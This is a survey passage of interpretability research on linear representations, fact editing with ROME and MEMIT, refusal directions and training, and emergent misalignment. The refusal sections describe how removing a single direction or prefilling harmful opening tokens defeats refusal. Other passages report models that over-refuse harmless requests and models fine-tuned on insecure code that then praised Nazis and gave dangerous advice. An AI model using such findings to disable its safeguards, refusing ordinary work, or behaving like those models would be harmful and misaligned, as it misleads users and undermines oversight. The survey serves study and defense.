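The weekday loop contradicts the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept has its own direction. Li and colleagues had already found in 2023 that truthfulness occupies several directions, and other researchers have found spirals for numbers and nested rings for the positions of words in a sequence. A loop is still partly linear, however. If the days form a circle in a flat plane, a linear classifier can pick out each day, and adding the right vector moves Monday's activation to Thursday's, but the straight path between them leaves the circle and misses Tuesday and Wednesday.

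The weak version, that some concepts have directions, is consistent with these results, but Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those concepts. They propose testing a separate claim for each combination of model, layer, concept and dataset, and stating whether the claim is that the concept can be read from the model or that the model uses it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly describes the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family".

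The counterevidence limits the hypothesis but does not overturn it. Directions work well for detecting many concepts and changing some behaviors, but finding a direction for one concept does not mean that another concept has one.

Researchers are starting to explain which concepts models represent linearly. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that two models represented the relation between countries and their capitals linearly, but not the relation between companies and their chief executives. Relations tended to be linear when their words often occurred together in the training data. It is not yet clear whether this frequency causes the linear structure or whether other factors also matter, but researchers can use the finding to guess whether a concept is likely to have a linear direction before they build a steering vector for it.

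## Editing facts in a model and what it showed about where facts are stored

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question and otherwise behaves as before. Steering, by contrast, changes the activations only while the program keeps adding the vector. The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test a theory about where language models store facts. ROME's success on its first tests seemed to confirm the theory, but later tests showed that the same edit works in almost any layer and that edits often fail to change the facts that follow from the new one.

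### Correcting one fact without retraining

A model trained in 2019 may still name Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson replaced her. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues used this example in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) to explain why developers need a way to correct models already in use. Retraining a large model to correct one fact takes too much computation. Fine-tuning it on the single corrected answer takes little, but the model may then fail on rewordings of the question or change its answers to unrelated questions.

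Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, had studied the same problem for image classifiers and translation systems. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, studied it for facts. One of their models gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia", and they trained a second network to predict the weight changes that would make it answer "Windhoek". Mitchell and colleagues' editor, MEND, also learns from examples how to change the weights, so neither method needs a theory of where the model stores its facts.

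Meng and colleagues started from such a theory. They described ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for updating models on a large scale.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

Each layer of a GPT model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier words, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the activation at each word separately. Both add their results to a running total that passes to the next layer. Causal tracing measures which of these results matter when the model completes a sentence like "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". It takes three kinds of run:

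1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the program records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but puts back one recorded activation, at one word and one layer. The rest of the computation then continues as usual.

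The tracing effect is the difference that the restored activation makes:

effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring one activation in the corrupted run raised the probability to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399. Repeating this restoration for every word and layer produces a map of where the information matters.

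Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. To get a clear signal from the MLPs, they restored about ten neighboring layers at a time, so the MLP effect can't be traced to a single layer.

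Researchers studying fact editing concluded that after a model reads a subject's full name, MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model knows about that subject. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant part to the end of the sentence. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an example of this retrieval in which a model reads the name "Jordan" and an MLP can retrieve associations such as "plays basketball".

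### Rewriting one entry in a matrix

ROME treats one weight matrix W in a middle-layer MLP as a memory. Multiplying W by a key k, which identifies the subject, gives a value v, which contains facts about that subject. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME needs the key for the Space Needle, k\*, and a new value, v\*.

It finds the key by placing short random texts before "The Space Needle" and averaging the MLP's internal activation at the end of the name. It finds the value by gradient descent, searching for an output that makes the model answer "Paris". A KL penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the Space Needle remains a tower. The program then changes the matrix:

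W′ = W + (v\* − W k\*) uᵀ / (u · k\*), with u = C⁻¹ k\*

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarizes the keys the layer receives in ordinary text, and using it to choose u disturbs the other entries as little as possible.

For a toy example, let C be the identity matrix, so that u = k\*, and let W return every key unchanged. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), and the edit should change its value from (1, 0), meaning "Seattle", to (0, 1), meaning "Paris". The formula gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value because its key is at right angles to the edited one. But for a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8), the value changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), so the edit has moved that subject's value toward "Paris" too.

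Similar side effects occur in real models. *But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post, describes an edit that made GPT-2 say cheese comes from something other than milk. The edit also changed the model's output for some kinds of cheese, such as cheddar, but not for "fromage", the French word for cheese. *ALOE* (2026) calls this an address problem, because an edit must reach every wording of the fact and nothing else.

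Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The first two columns of the table show how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects, such as another physicist.

| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
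|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. On average, it worked best at the end of the subject's name and in the middle layers, the region that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

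### Does tracing tell editors where to edit?

Tracing and editing results can agree on average even if they don't agree for individual facts. If tracing places one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, editing should work best at layer 5 for the first and layer 17 for the second. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact separately at nine different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer. They measured success by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

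The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects tended to be slightly harder to edit (correlation of −0.13).

However, tracing had little variation to explain, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other editing methods and tasks, including erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. In one task, the subject was made noisy as in causal tracing, and the edit had to restore the right answer. Tracing helped most there, but choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact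 still worked better than following the tracing results.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored in other layers, because each layer adds to a running total. Suppose layers 5 to 10 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", for a total of 6. An edit that makes layer 15 add 10 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer to "Paris", even though layer 15 contributed nothing to the original answer. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer stored the fact before the edit.

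Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. This would explain why edits succeed in many of those layers, but not why they also succeed near the beginning and end of the network. The conjecture drew on a finding that changing the order of a transformer's layers has little effect, but Hase and colleagues cite work in which swapping layers badly damaged the model. They left their own explanation for others to test.

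Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same weakness in evidence about truthfulness. They revisited Li and colleagues' steering experiment, which made Alpaca more truthful by changing selected attention heads. Ordinary steering vectors worked much better at the 16 selected heads than at 16 random ones, which suggested that the selected heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads could each, when edited alone, make the model about as truthful as fine-tuning across all its layers did. Truthfulness is not a stored fact, but the experiment shows that even an effective edit to a single head need not reveal where a behavior comes from.

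Causal tracing still has some support. Hase and colleagues think it correctly shows where a model carries information about a fact while processing a sentence, but that where to edit is a different question. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and tracing and editing again pointed to the same region, the early-to-middle MLPs at the end of the subject's name. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to a model that isn't a transformer. These results extend the average pattern to other kinds of models, but they don't show that tracing can locate an individual fact.

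### Facts that should have changed too

*But is it really in Rome?* reports that a GPT-2 model edited to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome placed it there when the prompt named the tower. When asked about Rome's sights without that name, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and it still placed the tower in Paris when prompted about that city. The editing method, ROME, changes what the model retrieves for one key, and prompts that don't name the tower don't use that key.

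*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested such consequences for 5,000 edits. For example, after an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the profession of Prince's sibling should change too. The editing methods failed to make consistent changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them. *MQuAKE* (2023), which tests longer chains of facts, proposes leaving the weights unchanged and keeping new facts in an external store.

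Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, offers an explanation for why models struggle to reason from facts edited by fine-tuning. The models could state a person's new country 97% to 100% of the time, but they correctly answered questions such as who heads that country's government or state only about 30% of the time. With their original facts, they answered such questions correctly 51% to 54% of the time. Shi found that the second step of the reasoning starts to read the person's country in the middle layers, where the activation usually still resembled the old country. Replacing this activation with the original model's activation for the new country raised one model's accuracy from 21–28% to about 54%. The model could therefore still combine facts, but fine-tuning had written the new fact in a form that the second step couldn't use.

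Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the activation toward the activation for the new country. Accuracy rose to between 62% and 71% across three models, which was higher than their accuracy on the original facts. The side effects remained large. The models lost between a third and just over half of their correct answers about other people's countries and similar facts.

This work also suggests that location matters after all. AlphaEdit, a successor of ROME that changes early MLP layers, was the only earlier method that moved the activation toward the new entity, and it helped with two-step questions to the extent that it did so. Hase and colleagues measured whether a model repeats a new fact, not whether it can reason with it, and the best layer to edit for repeating a fact may not be the best for reasoning with it.

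### Easy tests and accumulating damage

Many early tests made editing look more effective than it was because they supplied the correct words of the answer as the model wrote it. If the answer was "Horacio Coppola", the test gave the model "Horacio" before asking for the next word, even if the model would have started with another name. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed this help and let the models finish their answers. Six editing methods then corrected an average of 38.5% of one model's mistakes, compared with about 96% in earlier studies. ROME corrected 58.5%.

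Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models take account of the word "not". They used MEMIT, which spreads ROME's changes over several layers, and eight related editors. On one dataset, a Llama 3 model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of normal prompts and to 69.4% of prompts ending in "is not", for which that answer was wrong. The paper describes this as a collapse on all four datasets, but on one of them the figure for "is not" prompts was only 6.2%. Each model had received 2,000 edits, so accumulated damage may have contributed.

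This damage occurs because, as in the toy example, each edit slightly changes the output for every overlapping key, and these changes add up over thousands of edits. According to *But is it really in Rome?*, ROME could handle only about ten edits before the model got worse, while MEMIT could handle thousands. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 edits in sequence, success on realistic questions fell to about 10%.

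Newer methods hold up through many more edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) applied 20,877 edits to the same model. With MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other earlier editors, scores on general language tests fell almost to zero within about 4,000 edits, but with the paper's own method most scores stayed stable through all 20,877. *HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose different layers for different facts, and in its examples both early and recent edits survive after 20,000 edits.

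Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain part of this progress in *More Edits, More Stable*. They noticed that the longest-lasting editors all rescale each update using running statistics from earlier edits, and that performance collapses immediately without this step. They proved that the rescaling, combined with a standard form of regression, limits the size of the updates and makes them approach right angles to one another, so later edits interfere less with earlier ones.

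### What researchers now know about storage

The idea of an MLP as a memory has held up better than the attempt to find individual facts in it. It predates ROME, but it has since become more exact. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites several studies in which the number of facts a trained model stores grows with its size about as fast as theory allows. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) calculates how many associations a single matrix like the one in ROME can hold. For p associations between random vectors of d numbers each, the limit in an idealized version of the problem is

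p ln p = d² / 2

With d = 1,000, the matrix has a million entries and can hold about 46,500 associations. The formula gives the capacity of such a memory but can't be used to find which layers of a real model contain a particular fact.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply beyond facts. Researchers have mostly edited statements with a subject, a relation and an object, because these are easy to change and test. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that the resulting patterns may therefore be specific to factual recall. Meng and colleagues did not examine logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

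## Refusal training and how models recognize and decline harmful requests

Refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests. It changes how the model responds to a whole class of requests, whereas knowledge editing changes its answer to one question. Refusal training works well on direct requests, but trained models also refuse some harmless ones, and determined users can still get around the refusals. While investigating these faults, researchers found that models use partly separate mechanisms to recognize harmful requests and to decline them. Some newer training methods build on that finding.

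### Examples, comparisons and rewards

A model trained only to predict text will often answer a harmful request, because nothing in that training discourages it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 330 harmful instructions. The version trained only to predict text gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the chat version, which its developers had trained to refuse, gave none.

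Developers usually begin with examples. They pair harmful requests with polite refusals and mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity to minimize as

L = α Σ loss(refusal, given a harmful request) + (1 − α) Σ loss(helpful answer, given a harmless request)

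With α = 1, the model practices only refusing. With α = 0.2, each harmless example counts four times as much as each harmful one.

Preference training comes next, using a reward model or DPO. People compare two answers to each request and choose the less harmful one if the request is harmful, or the more helpful one if it is ordinary. These criteria conflict when a request is ambiguous, because a refusal is usually less harmful but rarely more helpful.

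### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) includes examples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Some are requests to translate or analyze a sentence that mentions violence. Another is a request to decode a short cipher whose hidden text is "whole but though red wine".

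XSTest, a standard benchmark for this problem, includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used it to compare three ways of training the same base models to refuse: plain fine-tuning on examples, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about why each request is safe or harmful, and a form of preference training that needs no reward model. The table also shows how often the Llama model gave harmful answers to 420 harmful requests, some direct and some disguised.

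| Training | Llama 3.1: harmful answers | Llama 3.1: safe prompts refused | Gemma 2: safe prompts refused | Qwen3: safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Examples | 34.3% | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| Examples with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| Preferences | 1.2% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

In all three models, preference training prevented more harmful answers than any other method tested. Its advantage may be partly due to its training data, which was a different mixture from that used for the other methods. After preference training, each model also refused about a third of the safe prompts in XSTest, according to a program that counted refusals by looking for stock phrases.

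Xue and colleagues attribute over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests, to the harmless wording in harmful training requests. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents also mentions an office and asks for an explanation of the steps. Training teaches the model to associate all of this wording with refusal, and the harmless parts become what Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

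To test this, they had a language model rewrite each harmful training request as a harmless one, keeping as much of the wording as possible. The filing cabinet example became a question about how to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They also made vaguer versions, the last of which asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office. Before refusal training, a Llama 3 model refused 3.63% of the close rewrites. After training with α = 0.2, it refused 71.37% of them and 45.38% of the vaguest versions, so it refused less often as the wording moved away from the training requests. With α = 1, it refused at least 96% of every version, but a model trained only to refuse would probably refuse almost anything.

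Xue and colleagues also tested a remedy based on this account, replacing about 22,000 general examples with 248 of these harmless rewrites, paired with helpful answers. Refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 95.75% to 0.99%, and refusals on a difficult over-refusal test fell from 99.85% to 59.21%. On one set of harmful requests, the share that the model answered rose from 1.36% to 7.95%, still far below the 85.71% before training. Xue and colleagues describe over-refusal as falling below its original level, but the rates they report for this model are above the original on all five tests.

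A remedy derived from an explanation is good evidence for that explanation. But it is hard to see how triggers alone could have made the model refuse nearly all the mathematics problems, which share little wording with requests for help with a crime.

### A refusal direction, then a cone

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared models' activations on harmful and harmless requests, as researchers do to make steering vectors. In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

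In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for refusal directions. Strengthening a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. Many directions met both requirements, and they formed cones with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every weighted sum of its basic directions in which no weight is negative. For example, if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the basic directions of a refusal cone, then (0.6, 0.8) must also cause refusal, but (1, −1) need not.

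The gradient search also found directions whose removal had smaller side effects. Removing Arditi and colleagues' direction from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its score on a test of common misconceptions from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing the new direction lowered it only to 67.9. Much of the earlier drop therefore came from an imprecise estimate of the direction rather than from removing refusal itself.

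Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test of independence, in which changing the activations along one direction must not disturb the other anywhere in the network. Some refusal directions passed this test. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found in four models that losing a single direction was still enough to disable refusal, so other directions did not act as backups. They also found that six quite different attacks all weakened the same direction.

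Other studies qualify the idea of a universal refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of tasks the model can't do, and found that their directions differed, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the direction for Belarusian closely matches the English one, while the direction for Bashkir is almost at right angles to it at the layer used for English (a cosine of −0.01). The Bashkir signal is strongest at later layers, so a comparison at one layer can miss it.

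Over-refusal is harder to isolate. Maskey and colleagues found that its average direction only partly overlapped with the direction for refusing harmful requests (cosine similarity 0.41), and that it changed from task to task. Weakening the general refusal direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones. The study covered one model, but it suggests why developers can't fix over-refusal just by weakening refusal in general.

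### Recognizing harm and declining it

Arditi and colleagues had found a direction that controls refusal, but had not settled whether it represents the model's judgment that a request is harmful or only its tendency to decline. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the latter by comparing activations at two points in the prompt. At the last word of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting that marks the start of the model's reply, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. When the model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations therefore resembled those for other harmful requests at the first point and those for acceptable requests at the second.

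The difference between groups gives a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test other than refusal rates, one where the two directions would have opposite effects. They followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "No" or "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". They also describe this test in a LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*.

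The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may simply promote refusal words, possibly including "No". An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model's judgment stayed the same. The switch to "Certainly" is more convincing, because a direction that only promoted refusal words would push the answer the other way.

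This distinction can help detect harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. A detector that reads the harmfulness signal inside Qwen2 was 75% accurate on one kind of disguised harmful request, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe content. Qwen2 had often recognized the harm in requests it did not refuse.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extended the result to GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before it answers. That model's harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly at right angles (cosine 0.16). In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the model's judgments. A similar effect in Llama 3.1 did not hold under a stricter control.

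### Moral knowledge that refusal doesn't use

Reblitz-Richardson also asked when the two abilities form. Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI releases intermediate versions of its OLMo models. Three directions that separate moral from neutral text were present early in OLMo-3's training on general text. After 1,000 steps, their cosine similarity to their final form was 0.869, and it reached 0.999 by the end of that stage. Fine-tuning on examples then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training did not rotate them further. The refusal direction was mostly new. Its cosine similarity to the closest equivalent in the base model was 0.155, about twice what a comparable random direction would give.

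To test whether refusal uses the model's moral knowledge, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite moral judgments. He copied part of the activation from one request in each pair into the other and measured the effect on the signals for moral judgment and refusal. The table shows how much of a full copy's effect he got by copying only some of the moral directions.

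| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on moral judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more than three of these directions does not increase the effect on refusal, though it continues to increase the effect on moral judgment. Copying a single direction for harmfulness had 33% of the full effect on refusal, so refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of what the model has learned about right and wrong.

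This experiment was small, with only 42 pairs. The leveling-off appeared in both batches, but a direct test of the difference between moral judgment and refusal was inconclusive. OLMo-3 is also weak at refusing, and declined only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test. In Llama 3.1, by contrast, copying the moral directions at a comparable layer had 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% on moral judgment, so its refusals draw broadly on moral knowledge. The evidence for Qwen was unclear, and for GPT-OSS it was only correlational.

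### Safety in the first few words

Refusal training also affects some parts of a reply more than others. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Qi and colleagues found that the Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. The base model had no refusal training, but its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. It had already learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows such an apology, so training it to refuse may require little more than changing how its replies begin.

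The KL divergence between the chat and base models, measured at each token of a harmful answer, was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and finishes one it has started with probability 0.8. The chance of a complete harmful answer is 0.4. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the chance falls to 0.0008, and the model looks almost perfectly safe in an ordinary test. But when the model does start a harmful answer, it still finishes it 80% of the time.

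Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, the model is almost never penalized for what it would write after starting to comply.

Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment and predicted that, if shallowness was the problem, training a model to recover from a bad start would make its refusals more robust. They fine-tuned the chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary requests. When the first five tokens of a reply were already harmful, the original model went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the new one. An automated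 attack they had not trained against also succeeded less often, falling from 36.5% to 18.4%. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

They also predicted that protecting only the opening tokens would preserve refusal during later fine-tuning, which can accidentally weaken it. After ordinary training on summaries of conversations, the chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarize almost as well. Both predictions could easily have failed, so this is one of the better-tested explanations of a safety technique.

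Later work supports and extends this account. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens well into a reply, between positions 20 and 100. Training in stages of increasing difficulty gave an average of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's activations become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, although they show up mainly at tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model therefore continues to recognize harm throughout the reply, even though its tendency to decline is shallow, as one would expect if recognizing and declining are separate.

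### Training methods that used the findings

In *HARC* (July 2026), Chua, Wu and colleagues tried to close the gap between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. They found that some successful attacks suppress a model's refusal signal but leave its harmfulness signal high, while others suppress both. When both are suppressed, the model often recognizes the harm only while writing its answer, which is too late for it to refuse.

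Their method trains a model to produce both signals together. Let p(harm) and p(refusal) be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions. For a harmful request, the added loss is

max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

where m is the level that each signal should reach. Suppose m is 0.5 and the model recognizes a request as harmful but isn't about to refuse, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss pushes both signals toward zero or below. The same terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply, to catch harm that the model recognizes late, and a KL penalty keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

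The method from Chua and colleagues cut the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5, with slightly less over-refusal than before. Both directions it uses come from the work of Arditi and Zhao and their colleagues, so understanding clearly led back to a better fix. It is less clear that the link between the signals helped, because the loss raises each signal separately and the training also includes ordinary examples of refusal. Chua and colleagues used standard attacks, and the history of image defenses is a reason to wait for tests with attacks designed against this method.

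Coalson and Hong tried to fix the other weakness, that refusal depends too much on a single direction. They wanted refusal to work like equipment designed to stay safe when part of it fails. Their training method, published in February 2026, proceeds in rounds. Each round finds a direction that the model currently needs to refuse, disables it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The model has to develop a new mechanism each time, and the finished model can use all of them.

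The six attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, the lowest rate among the methods the researchers compared. The models still answered an average of 88.5% of harmless prompts. But the training data included 200 prompts from XSTest, so a good score on that benchmark is weak evidence that the models will answer unfamiliar kinds of harmless request. The method finds refusal directions with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search, and the researchers confirmed after training that the models had several independent ones.

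### Changes that came from elsewhere

The best-known changes to refusal training at the large companies did not come from studying models' activations. In 2024, for example, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI argued that earlier models had to infer the rules from examples and reply without time to think.

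Nguyen and colleagues' comparison gives some independent support for training with reasoning, although they did not test OpenAI's method. Adding reasoning to the examples reduced over-refusal in all three models. In Llama and Qwen, it also made the refusal signal rise gradually through the network, whereas after the other two kinds of training the signal peaked in particular layers. But none of the three methods spread refusal over many components, preserved general ability and kept refusals correctable with small edits all at once. In Reblitz-Richardson's small tests of GPT-OSS, the content of the reasoning could reverse the model's decision in either direction, so reasoning can undermine a justified refusal as well as correct a mistaken one.

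Refusal training teaches a model to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on whether the request is harmful. But a user's intentions are often unclear from the request, so OpenAI introduced safe completions in 2025. This training method evaluates the model's answer rather than the request, and rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. If a user asks about a subject with both legitimate and dangerous uses, the model can explain the general principles and leave out the dangerous details.

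*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) examines how eight models reply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, for whom a refusal can itself be harmful. One model, Phi-4-mini, failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. The general refusal direction, computed without any posts of this kind, seemed to be partly responsible. Suppressing it in two models made them engage more, but their replies didn't reliably become safer and sometimes became riskier. Giving the models a response protocol developed with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies.

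Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, moves further from lists of things to decline. It explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants and keeps firm rules only for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic was concerned that rules applied without understanding may generalize badly to situations nobody foresaw. This concern resembles the problem of refusal triggers, where a model learns the wording of forbidden requests along with the harm in them, but the constitution did not draw on Xue and colleagues' paper, which came out two months later.

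Explaining reasons might lead a model to base its refusals on more of its moral knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether that would make refusals harder to remove, and the evidence from Llama 3.1 is only somewhat encouraging. Llama 3.1's refusals already draw broadly on moral knowledge but can still be disabled, although disabling them lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to about 60%.

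## Inoculation prompting and how narrow training spreads

Refusal training can teach a model to decline requests that merely resemble harmful ones. Training on a narrow kind of bad behavior can also have broader effects, and these are sometimes much worse. For example, a model that learns to write unsafe code may start giving harmful answers about medicine or politics, which is called emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behavior during training, reduces emergent misalignment in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returns when a prompt resembles those used in training. Both the successes and the failures have helped researchers study how models generalize, though they don't yet agree on an explanation.

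### From insecure code to unrelated harm

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant gave users insecure code without being asked to and without warning them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing like this. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

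Betley and colleagues also trained models on a control dataset with the same insecure answers, but in which users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models showed almost no broad misalignment, so the code alone can't explain the spread. Betley and colleagues suggested that the assistant's apparent intentions matter. An assistant that hides a flaw from a user seems malicious, unlike one that writes a flawed example for a teacher.

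Even harmless training examples can cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

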